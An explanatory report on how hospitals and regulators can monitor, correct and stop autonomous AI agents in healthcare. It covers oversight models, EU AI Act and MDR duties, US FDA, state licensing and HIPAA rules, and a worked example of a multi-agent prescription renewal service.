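# Human oversight of autonomous AI agents in healthcare: how to write and enforce rules for monitoring, feedback and control

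## AI agents in healthcare and the people who oversee them

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan a series of steps and carry them out through tools such as a records or prescribing system. Hospitals, insurers and telehealth companies now use agents to search records, prepare orders, file insurance requests and renew prescriptions. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people see what an agent does, correct it and stop it. Some organisations have a clinician approve each action before it takes effect, while others check the results after the agent has acted, sometimes only a sample of them.

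### What makes a system an agent

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, whereas a diagnostic model takes an input and returns an output. In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) give the example of a chest X-ray model, which only produces a prediction. A simple chatbot does much the same with text. They divide an agent's work into planning (breaking the goal into steps), action (querying records, running calculations, preparing reports), reflection (checking the results) and memory (keeping the patient's context from one step to the next). If a clinician asks an agent to optimise a patient's blood-thinning treatment, it can fetch the guideline, estimate the risk of bleeding, check for drug interactions and recommend a schedule of tests.

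*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies systems by their design rather than their underlying model. It counts a system as an agent if it does at least one of the following: runs in several steps where earlier results shape later ones, calls on outside tools or databases as needed, keeps a memory of the task, or divides the work among several roles. It excludes static prediction and single-turn question answering. A hospital can therefore turn a chatbot into an agent without changing the model, by connecting it to prescribing software and letting it run in a loop.

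Requiring only one of those four conditions is a weak test, because a program that merely remembers the earlier steps of a task would pass even if it had no access to patient records. For oversight, the ability to act matters most. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a handbook chapter for academic medical centres, puts the safety boundary between suggesting and executing. A clinician who reads a wrong suggestion may notice the error before anything happens, but if an agent files a wrong request with an insurer, the error is in another organisation's system before anyone looks.

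An agent can take many steps to complete one task. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), which tests agents on retrieving data, placing orders, prescribing and writing notes in a records system, each task takes an average of 27 tool calls (requests from the agent to another program). A rule that a person must approve "every step" therefore has to specify whether steps include reading a laboratory result or only actions with consequences, such as placing an order.

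### Agents in use in 2025 and 2026

Most healthcare agents still gather evidence, draft documents and propose actions for a clinician to confirm, according to *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the technology. For example, "Chart with Art", a feature from the American records system supplier Epic, searches clinical data and fills in sets of orders in advance, but the orders remain drafts until a clinician signs them. In Utah, doctors were still reviewing the work of Doctronic's prescription renewal system in August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, though the company plans to move to checking samples.

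*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes agents that already handle prior authorisation, the insurer's permission for a treatment, without a clinician reviewing each case. The agents interpret clinical data, match it to the insurer's criteria and submit the result. The chapter names no hospital and gives no count, so it is hard to tell how common this is.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Google's AMIE system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred patients had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took their history and presented possible diagnoses, and the doctor they were due to see received the transcript and a summary. A physician watched every conversation by screen share but did not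 approve AMIE's messages before the patient read them. The physician was instructed to interrupt for any of four reasons: immediate concern about harm to the patient or others, significant distress caused by the conversation, potential for clinical harm, or a request from the patient to stop.

The physicians did not have to stop any of the 100 conversations. That is encouraging, but the result is still statistically consistent with a true rate of about 3 stops per 100 conversations, and the researchers had excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints. AMIE is also a borderline case of an agent. It plans its questions and updates its summary of the patient as the conversation proceeds, but it placed no orders, and the researchers did not show its management plans to patients or doctors.

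AI agents are being given more to do in healthcare. In October 2026 Epic launched a capability that lets its agents perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). The same month Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). People writing oversight rules still have few studies of agents in real clinics to draw on. A mapping of 557 studies found that the evidence still comes mainly from public benchmarks, simulations, retrospective data and small expert assessments (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI in medicine*).

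### Monitoring, feedback and control

Monitoring means seeing which records agents open, what they conclude and what they send. Feedback means using what people learn from monitoring to correct the agents by changing their instructions, data, permissions or model. Control means limiting what agents can do, stopping them and reversing what they have done.

The Boston trial included some monitoring, feedback and control. The physician could monitor each conversation on a shared screen and control it through the authority to interrupt. After each conversation, the physician spoke to the patient, corrected any errors AMIE had made and completed a short survey about interruptions. Correcting an error helped that patient, but a record of the error becomes feedback in the sense used here only if someone then changes the system.

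None of these activities can replace the others. If a hospital logs every action but gives nobody the authority to suspend an agent, it can't stop the agent when something goes wrong. A hospital that suspends a faulty agent without finding the cause will probably have to suspend it again. Dinc and Ardic also argue for oversight before, during and after use. Before use, specialists should test an agent on ambiguous and unusual cases. During use, staff should look for odd patterns of queries or actions, and afterwards they should look for systematic errors and for differences between groups of patients.

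### When the person steps in

Oversight takes three forms, which differ in when a person gets involved:

- Prior approval: a person must accept each action before it takes effect. Many documents call this "human in the loop".
- Live supervision: agents act on their own while a person watches and can intervene. The usual phrase is "human on the loop".
- Later review: agents act on their own, and a person checks all or some of the actions afterwards.

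Rules should avoid "loop" phrases such as "human on the loop" because writers use them to mean different things. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, for instance, applies "human on the loop" to a person who reads the logs after the fact. A hospital that buys a system sold as having a human on the loop could get a physician who monitors it live, or an analyst who reads its logs the following week.

Prior approval can prevent a harmful action if the reviewer examines it properly. The handbook chapter gives the example of a clinician who approves an order in under five seconds. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes such approvals likely. Live supervision can stop an action partway through, but it requires constant attention. In Boston it took one physician per conversation, so routine use would save a clinic little physician time. Later review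 cannot prevent the action, and how much harm it can still limit depends on how soon the reviewer finds the error and whether anyone can undo it.

A single service can use all three, with prior approval for prescriptions, say, and later review for appointments.

### The parties

The developer, which EU law calls the "provider", builds the system and places it on the market. The deploying organisation, or "deployer", is the hospital, clinic, insurer or company that uses it. The reviewer is the person assigned to approve, supervise or check what agents do. The patient bears the consequences and may also have some control, as in Boston, where a patient could end the conversation by asking.

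Regulators are the public authorities that permit, inspect or forbid these systems. In the United States, the federal government traditionally regulates medical technology and the states oversee medical professionals, as ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains. An agent that prescribes resembles both a technology and a professional, so it may be unclear which regulator is responsible for it.

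In the Boston trial, Google developed the system, the medical center deployed it, and seven of the center's physicians acted as reviewers. Roles are often less clearly divided in commercial arrangements. Epic lets healthcare organisations create their own agents, so a hospital can be the deploying organisation and, in part, the developer. If its agent then works inside another company's application, a third organisation also affects the result. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, warn that as agents spread across departments and vendors, health systems end up with duplicate agents, unclear accountability and permissions that are no longer needed. They propose a central register that names an accountable person or unit for every agent. Their evidence for the wider framework is a simulation built on assumed probabilities, but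 the case for naming an owner hardly depends on it.

Dinc and Ardic hold that accountability stays with licensed professionals, who have the authority to accept, modify or reject what an agent recommends. This is reasonable when the professional reviews the case before the agent acts, but much harder to defend when a clinician learns of the action from a log, too late to reject it.

### Laws, standards, guidance and contracts

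Rules for oversight come from several places, and they do not all have the same force.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislatures, and regulators using powers that legislatures give them | Binds everyone within its scope |
| Technical standard | Standards bodies and industry groups | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
| Professional guidance | Medical colleges and associations | Does not bind as law, though courts and licensing boards may treat it as evidence of good practice |
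| Contract | The organisations that sign it | Binds only those organisations |

The EU's AI Act and HIPAA, the American health privacy statute, are laws. HIPAA sets no controls specific to agents, as Prakash and colleagues note, but its requirements on access and auditing still apply to systems that handle patient information. SMART on FHIR is a technical standard for limiting which parts of a record a program may open. The risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency, is voluntary, even though a government body wrote it.

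Professional guidance can be influential without being legally binding. In June 2026 the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, sent a non-binding letter urging Utah's medical licensing board to press for physician oversight of AI prescription renewals. Utah's trial of these renewals runs under a contract between the state and Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reports that the two parties have already agreed to adjust the scope of data collection. This flexibility is useful in a trial, but it also lets the two signatories change an oversight duty without asking anyone else.

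### An example: one renewal request

A hypothetical hospital medication service has five agents. An intake agent talks to patients, a records agent reads their files, a medication agent prepares renewals, a scheduling agent books appointments, and a coordinating agent divides the work among the others and combines their results. Only the coordinating agent can send a prescription to a pharmacy. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) describes comparable teams that researchers have built, in which agents act as emergency clinicians, pharmacists and coordinators.

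A 67-year-old man who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure asks for another 90 days' supply.

1. The intake agent confirms his identity and asks about new symptoms and other medicines. He can ask for a person at any time, and a nurse watching the conversation could take over.
2. The coordinating agent opens a case, and the records agent retrieves his medication list, allergies, blood pressure readings and test results. His last kidney and potassium test was 14 months ago. A person could check here that the list is current, since an error at this point passes to every later agent.
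3. The medication agent compares the request with the hospital's rules, which call for a test within the past 12 months. It prepares a 30-day renewal and an order for a blood test. If the records conflicted, it would hand the case to a clinician, which is known as escalation.
4. The coordinating agent presents both drafts to the reviewer, a clinician with authority to prescribe, together with the reasons and the data behind them. The reviewer can accept, change or refuse them. This is the point of prior approval.
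5. The scheduling agent books the blood test. The patient or a clerk can move or cancel the appointment, so the hospital leaves bookings to later review.
6. The coordinating agent sends the prescription. A supervisor watching the outgoing queue could hold it. Once it has gone, staff can still ask the pharmacy to cancel it, until the patient collects the tablets.
7. The following week a reviewer reads a sample of cases in the audit log, the protected record of what each agent saw, decided and did. If this renewal was a mistake, the patient may have been taking the tablets for days. The reviewer can telephone him, and can report the fault so that someone corrects the system.

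The hospital does not need to put a person at each of these points, and doing so would probably take longer than having a doctor handle the renewal from the start. The most important choice is whether to put a reviewer at step 4. Without one, the five agents would do the same work, but the first professional to look at the prescription might be the pharmacist filling it.

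## Identifying the oversight duties in European law

The European Union's main rules on human oversight are in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. They cover only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so a hospital must establish how a system is classed before it can know which duties apply. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 sets out the duties of organisations that deploy them. For medical devices, both articles take effect in August 2028, and EU lawmakers may still change how they apply.

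### When medical software counts as high-risk

Medical software can become high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU safety laws, if the relevant law requires an independent body to assess the product. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) is one of those laws. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, whether or not the software is a medical device. These uses include triage of emergency patients, decisions about who is eligible for public healthcare services, and risk assessment for health insurance.

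Whether software is a medical device depends largely on the purpose its manufacturer gives it, as Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues explain in *The EU AI Act* (2026), a guide for hospitals. Under Rule 11 of the MDR, software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs to class IIa or higher. An independent "notified body" must assess software in these classes. An agent that recommends whether to renew a blood pressure medicine is therefore very likely to be high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. Most class I software is not high-risk under that article, because its manufacturer can assess it without a notified body.

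In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to narrow the meaning of "safety component". AI that serves only efficiency, automation or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules by describing a record-retrieval component as a convenience if a missed allergy could injure a patient.

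### What Article 14 requires of the developer

Paragraph 1 requires the system to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Testing before release is therefore not enough. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under misuse that the developer could reasonably foresee. Such misuse arguably includes a clinician approving renewals without reading them.

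Paragraph 3 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The developer builds some measures into the system, where technically feasible, and identifies others for the deploying organisation to carry out. In the hypothetical medication service, the developer could build in a block that stops the coordinating agent from sending a prescription without approval, while the hospital would have to put a qualified prescriber on duty. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from a German technical organisation that sells compliance services, notes that the developer must describe such measures in the instructions for use. A hospital should ask for those instructions before it signs a contract, since they determine how many staff it will need.

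Paragraph 4 contains the most specific requirements. The developer must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Article 14(4) | What the person must be able to do | What this could mean in the medication service |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | The reviewer knows that the records agent cannot see prescriptions from other hospitals |
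| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | The screen shows the laboratory result beside the agent's recommendation, and training covers over-reliance |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The reviewer can see why the agent proposed 30 days' supply instead of 90 |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The reviewer refuses the draft, or staff ask the pharmacy to cancel a prescription |
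| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A supervisor stops the agents, and staff receive a list of unfinished cases |

Points (d) and (e) are harder to satisfy for an agent than for a diagnostic model, because staff may be unable to reverse a prescription that the agent has already sent. Stopping the agent can also cause harm. If a supervisor halts it after it has booked the blood test but before it has renewed the medicine, the patient may run out of tablets. A "safe state" for an agent therefore has to include a plan for unfinished tasks.

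Article 14 does not require a person to approve each medical action. Paragraph 5 imposes such a rule only for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Because the lawmakers wrote no similar rule for prescriptions, a developer can argue that live supervision satisfies Article 14. Later review as the only form of oversight would be harder to defend, because paragraphs 1 and 4 require that people can oversee the system during use and intervene in its operation.

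### What Article 26 requires of the hospital

Article 26(2) requires the deploying organisation to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act does not define these terms, but a nurse who notices a fault and has to ask the vendor's permission to pause the agents lacks authority. A doctor with 400 renewals to approve in a shift probably lacks support, however good the training was.

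The hospital must also follow the instructions for use, ensure that the input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative, monitor the system, and suspend it if it presents a risk. The duty on input data matters for agents because they draw on the hospital's own records, such as the medication list. Article 26 also requires the hospital to report serious incidents.

The 2026 amendment left Article 26 unchanged but weakened a more general duty on training. Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that staff had sufficient "AI literacy". It now requires them only to take measures to support its development, and the European Union states that they need not guarantee any specific level. This change matters less for high-risk systems, because Article 26 still requires competent reviewers. In an EU study cited by Dennstädt and colleagues, only 26% of hospital representatives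 felt ready for the Act's obligations.

### The duty to keep logs

Under Article 12, the developer must build a high-risk system so that it automatically logs events throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, follow the system's performance after sale and monitor its operation. Articles 19 and 26(6) require the developer and the deploying organisation to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

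Six months is short for the medication service. A patient could receive a 90-day renewal, slowly lose kidney function and come back after the hospital has deleted the log. The hospital should set a longer period, and national rules on medical records may require it to.

Article 12 also doesn't list the fields that a medical system must record, as it does for remote biometric identification alone. A developer might log the final prescription and the reviewer's approval but omit the messages between agents. If the records agent had passed on an old medication list, the log would not show it, and this is what an investigator would most need to know. A hospital that wants those messages logged should require this in its contract.

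### When the duties apply

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages. The European Union postponed the high-risk rules in its 2026 amendment because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates are now:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as emergency triage.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the laws in Annex I, including medical devices.

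European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the same dates. Some guidance is out of date on this point, including the article in which Dennstädt and colleagues tell hospitals to prepare for August 2026.

Under Article 111(2), the Act's rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A vendor that lawfully sells one unit before then can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A vendor that launches a prescribing agent in July 2028 could therefore sell it for years without complying with Article 14. But vendors update agents often, so the exemption could end sooner if regulators treat a new underlying model as a significant change in design. For systems intended for public authorities, developers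 and deploying organisations must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Whether that deadline covers a public hospital may depend on its legal status.

The delay did not satisfy those who think the Act requires too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time.

### The AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation

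The MDR has no requirement for human oversight, as the law firm Hogan Lovells points out in *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*. The regulation requires manufacturers to show that a device is safe and performs as intended. For a prescribing agent, this involves clinical evidence, risk management and post-market surveillance, but no article requires that a person can override or stop the system, as the AI Act does. A medical device that is also high-risk AI must comply with both laws, and the developer can show compliance in a single conformity assessment under the MDR.

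Medical devices remain in Section A of Annex I of the AI Act, where the high-risk requirements apply directly, despite proposals to change this. For products in Section B, only a handful of the Act's articles apply, and the sector's own law has to supply the rest. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of the MDR that would make the device rules the primary framework, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). In the separate negotiations on the AI Act, the European Parliament also wanted to move AI requirements into sector laws. The industry association MedTech Europe reports that the Council, which represents national governments, wanted both sets of rules to apply and prevailed. The final text moved only machinery to Section B.

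Manufacturers argue that the change would make compliance simpler by creating a single route. The campaign group Health Action International opposed it in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), arguing that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful obligations. The treatment of machinery partly supports this concern. The Commission must write the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14, and some of the developer's other duties into the machinery rules, but it does not have to include Article 26. If lawmakers moved medical devices to Section B on the same terms, developers would still have to make oversight possible, but the AI Act would no longer require hospitals to assign competent people to do it.

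That could still happen, because the reform of the MDR is not yet law. Redacción Médica reported in November 2026 that Parliament would vote on it in December (*La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). Parliament's public health committee has approved revisions that largely retain the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. For now, medical devices remain in Section A.

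The Commission can also reduce the overlap without moving devices. By 2 August 2027 it must adopt rules specifying where product law already gives equal or better protection, so that particular AI Act requirements need not apply in full. This power covers Articles 12, 14 and 19 but not Article 26. The Commission would struggle to show that the MDR offers protection equivalent to Article 14 as long as the MDR has no provision on human oversight.

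### The planned standard and the Spanish guideline

Article 14 does not specify how quickly a stop control must work or how a developer should show that reviewers can interpret an output. A planned European standard, EN 18229-1, which deals with logging and transparency as well as human oversight, is supposed to help with such questions. According to VDE, it will cover how oversight fits into risk management, how to build it into a system and which measures the deploying organisation should take. It will also cover what the instructions for use should contain, including the competence that reviewers need.

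The standard is still in development. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for a set of AI standards, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research reports that by October 2026 only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

Once the EU publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The standard is voluntary, but a developer who uses another method has to show that the method is adequate. The presumption concerns the system's design, so a hospital that buys a conforming product still has to meet its own duties under Article 26. The amendments to the Act require the Commission to issue guidelines on that article.

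Until the standard arrives, one of the more detailed official documents is a guideline from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025). It is not legally binding, and AESIA last revised it in December 2025, before the amendment. It works through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph and adds several practical measures:

- A "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces mistakes to test whether its users rely on it too much.
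- Acceptance tests, through which the deploying organisation confirms that the system supports the legal requirements before using it.
- A governance group that includes managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors.
- Training that ends with an assessment of what staff have learned.

The forced error mode is the most useful of these because a hospital can record how many planted mistakes its reviewers catch and so show whether its oversight works. A training certificate shows only that someone attended. A live service would need safeguards to stop planted errors from reaching a pharmacy.

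AESIA illustrates its advice with an insulin pump. Doctors should receive information, in medical language, that lets them check whether doses are having the right effect. Technicians should receive the same information in technical terms, and patients should get an explanation like the one their doctor would give. This is easy to apply to a single device, but five agents contribute to each decision in the medication service, so the developer would also have to show the reviewer which agent supplied which fact.

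### Which part of the hospital's software is the "system"?

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. If the hypothetical hospital were in the EU, each of its five agents could meet that definition, and so could the service as a whole. The definition leaves open whether a multi-agent system counts as one AI system or several. The 2026 amendment mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess products, not in a rule about oversight.

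The choice matters because the agents would probably fall into different risk categories if the hospital classified them separately. The medication agent recommends treatment, so it would almost certainly be high-risk. The scheduling agent looks like an appointment tool, which Dennstädt and colleagues place in the minimal-risk category. The intake agent might pass for a chatbot that mainly has to tell patients they are talking to AI. The records agent only retrieves documents, so a vendor could present it as an efficiency tool.

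The agents in this service depend on one another. If the intake agent fails to ask about a new medicine, or the records agent misses an allergy, the medication agent can make a dangerous recommendation even when it works as designed. The exception for AI whose failure would endanger health is a good reason to treat the intake and records agents as safety components. But the whole service is better read as one high-risk system, because its purpose is to renew medicines, the reviewer receives one combined result, and stopping it safely means stopping all the agents together. The scheduling agent could be left out if it handled only ordinary appointments, but here it books the blood tests that later renewals depend on.

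### Who is the developer if the hospital assembles the agents?

The Act's term "provider" includes an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name, including for its own use. If the hospital buys the complete medication service from one vendor, the vendor is the provider. If it combines agents from several vendors and runs the result under its own name, the hospital is probably the provider of the combined system as well as its user. It would then have to meet Article 14 and the other design requirements in addition to Article 26.

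A hospital can also become the developer by changing what a product is for. Under Article 25, an organisation that gives a general-purpose assistant a high-risk purpose, such as deciding on renewals, takes on the developer's obligations. The European Union's amendment requires the original developer to help by supplying technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original developer is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A hospital should check for such a clause before it starts building, because it could otherwise have to give regulators documents that nobody is required to supply to it.

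Systems that hospitals build themselves may also escape some oversight duties. Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts devices that a hospital makes and uses only internally from most of the regulation, including assessment by a notified body. The exemption has conditions, such as the lack of a suitable equivalent on the market. Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, a system is high-risk only if it requires independent assessment, so a hospital could argue that its home-built system is not high-risk. If regulators accepted this, a hospital that built its own agents would have fewer oversight duties than one that bought them. Hospitals and standards committees can avoid this by applying the same oversight rules to home-built and purchased agents.

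### Does the duty fall on clinicians who cannot verify the system?

One objection to legal rules on human oversight is that they make clinicians answer for technology they cannot check. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues argue in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) that when clinicians rely on opaque algorithms, it becomes unclear whether they or the developers are responsible. The paper cites research estimating that clinicians wrongly accept an AI's confirmation of their own mistaken view in 5% to 30% of decisions, and that explanations of the AI's reasoning do not meaningfully reduce this. If so, the interpretation tools that Article 14 mentions may not help a reviewer much. The Spanish guideline adds to the concern because, in its comments on automation bias, AESIA places final responsibility for a decision on the people who interact with the system.

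Article 14 of the AI Act requires the developer to make oversight possible, and Article 26 requires the deploying organisation to provide capable reviewers who have authority and support. A doctor employed by a hospital is normally neither the developer nor the deploying organisation. If the hospital gives that doctor ten seconds to review each prescription renewal, the hospital risks breaching Article 26. A doctor who runs an independent practice and buys an agent for it is also the deploying organisation, so the Article 26 duties apply to that doctor.

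This answers the objection as far as the Act is concerned, but clinicians are still subject to national negligence law and professional discipline. A court could find that a doctor should have caught an error even if the hospital had also broken the law.

Verifying a case is different from verifying a system. The reviewer in the medication service cannot inspect the model's internal workings, but can confirm in the patient's record that the last potassium test was 14 months ago. This kind of oversight is realistic if the hospital provides the record and enough time to read it. No individual reviewer can tell from one patient's file how often the agents go wrong across thousands of patients, so that testing falls to the developer and the hospital.

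## Identifying the duties and gaps in United States law

The United States has no general law on human oversight of AI agents in healthcare. Existing duties come mainly from three bodies of law written for other purposes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, the states license people to practise medicine, and HIPAA, the health privacy statute, requires organisations to control and record access to patient information. Some states have also begun to require a person to make certain decisions, mostly refusals of insurance coverage. An agent that renews prescriptions on its own can raise questions under all of these laws without any of them clearly requiring someone to supervise it.

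### Devices, doctors and patient records

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a medical device largely by its intended use. Software intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease can be a device, and FDA can then require evidence that it is safe and effective before the developer sells it. FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Most reached the market because the developer showed that the device was "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale.

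Few earlier devices resemble a prescribing agent. One of the closest is UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps developers apply to FDA, describes UpDoc as a language model for conversation with an underlying fixed protocol and a supervising clinician.

States, not FDA, regulate the practice of medicine. They license doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and their boards can suspend a professional who practises carelessly. These laws are written on the assumption that a person treats the patient. Federal drug law relies on state licensing, because a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer it, and the states decide who that is. In the hypothetical medication service, an agent can prepare the lisinopril renewal, but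 a licensed person still has to issue it, except under special arrangements such as Utah's trial.

The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if both the state and FDA had authorised it. Requiring both makes sense, since FDA knows how to evaluate a product and a state knows how its clinics and pharmacies work.

HIPAA's Security Rule is more directly useful for monitoring. Hospitals, insurers and their contractors must limit access to electronic patient information to people "or software programs" with access rights. They must also record and examine activity in the systems that hold this information, and review those records regularly. The records agent therefore needs its own defined permissions, and the hospital must be able to see what it opened. But a log that satisfies HIPAA could record that the agent read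 the medication list at 10:04 and not why another agent then proposed 30 days' supply. HIPAA also does not cover every company that handles health information. It may not apply to a consumer app that works for neither a provider nor an insurer.

If the hospital removed the reviewer at step 4 of the renewal and let the coordinating agent send prescriptions under a doctor's name, the FDA could examine whether the software was a medical device. The medical board could investigate the doctor, and the privacy regulator could inspect the access records. None of them would have a clear duty to check whether the hospital had assigned enough competent people to oversee the agents, as Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deploying organisations to do.

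### When decision-support software escapes device regulation

In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device. One is administrative software, including tools for appointments, billing and checking eligibility for benefits, so FDA would probably not regulate the scheduling agent. Another is clinical decision support, which advises professionals about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It is excluded only if it meets all four conditions below.

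| Condition | Medication service with a reviewer | The same service without one |
|---|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment | Probably met, since the agents read records and individual test results | Probably met |
| It displays or analyses medical information | Met | Met |
| It supports a health professional or makes recommendations to one | Met, since a clinician receives the draft | Not met, since the agent sends an order |
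| It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that the professional need not rely primarily on the software | Met if the reviewer can see the reasons and the data | Not met, since no professional reviews the recommendation |

FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Among other questions, FDA considers whether the software supports or replaces a professional's judgment and whether the professional can check the basis for a recommendation, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The revision also relaxed FDA's position, so that FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules solely because software offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. A draft that offers the reviewer only a 30-day renewal could therefore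 still qualify.

An agent that acts without review fits the exemption badly because the last two conditions assume that a professional will make the decision. The pharmacist who fills a renewal usually receives the order without the agent's reasons or the patient's potassium results, so a developer could not easily argue that the pharmacist reviews the decision. The exemption also covers only advice to professionals, so an intake agent that told the patient to stop taking his tablets would fall outside it.

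The test depends on what the software is intended to do, which leaves a gap when a hospital uses it differently. If a developer sold the service with a review screen and a hospital later switched on automatic sending, it might be unclear who had to seek FDA's authorisation. If the hospital instead left reviewers too little time for each case, the software might still qualify for the exemption even though nobody was really checking its recommendations. A hospital can protect itself by asking the developer to state in writing which settings the exemption depends on, and by treating any change to them as it would a new product.

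Software that fails the four conditions is subject to FDA review only if it also meets the definition of a device. Even then, FDA sometimes chooses not to enforce its requirements for low-risk functions.

### What FDA is considering

FDA set out its ideas on newer systems in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026. Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, underlies most of the agents now entering healthcare. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and FDA leaves open whether it already has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

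Binding policy could take a long time. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that FDA issued its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later.

FDA proposes to judge risk on two scales. One is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The other is what the software does, which Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, sets out as four levels:

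1. Non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
2. Information that directs action, such as telling a patient to go to an emergency department.
3. Action under a health professional's supervision.
4. Fully autonomous action.

Risk depends on more than autonomy. In FDA's examples, which Innolitics reproduces, an AI that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks as lower risk than one that autonomously starts a set of orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke. Advice on adjusting insulin ranks high even though it is only information. FDA also looks at substance over wording. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction may not stop it from being one, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes. A conversation can also start with general information and drift into telling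 the patient what to do.

The third level is too broad to serve as an oversight rule because it could cover both prior approval and live supervision. The FDA would need to separate the two before a hospital could use the scale to decide on staffing.

FDA does not propose separate rules for agents either. It asks whether their autonomy, use of tools and chains of actions call for additional evaluation and oversight. According to Hall Render, agents used for documentation, care coordination or patient outreach may fall outside FDA's jurisdiction, while an agent that controls another medical device or takes clinically significant action may fall within it. This distinction could split the medication service into regulated and unregulated parts, much as classifying its agents separately would under the EU's AI Act.

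### How the competency approach would work

Conventional software testing checks whether a known set of inputs produces the expected outputs. A generative system accepts almost any input and can give different answers to the same question, so no developer can test every case. Medical schools and boards cannot test doctors on every case either, so they test a sample of knowledge and skills, supervise early practice and reassess later. FDA is considering adapting this method for devices.

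The first stage is benchmarking, in which developers would test the product outside patient care. They would test it as they intend to deploy it, with its instructions and tools, and not just the underlying model. Innolitics lists ten elements that the tests might cover, depending on the device's use and risk. Three are about safety, four are about clinical proficiency, two are about reliability across situations and groups of patients, and one is about the skills specific to agents.

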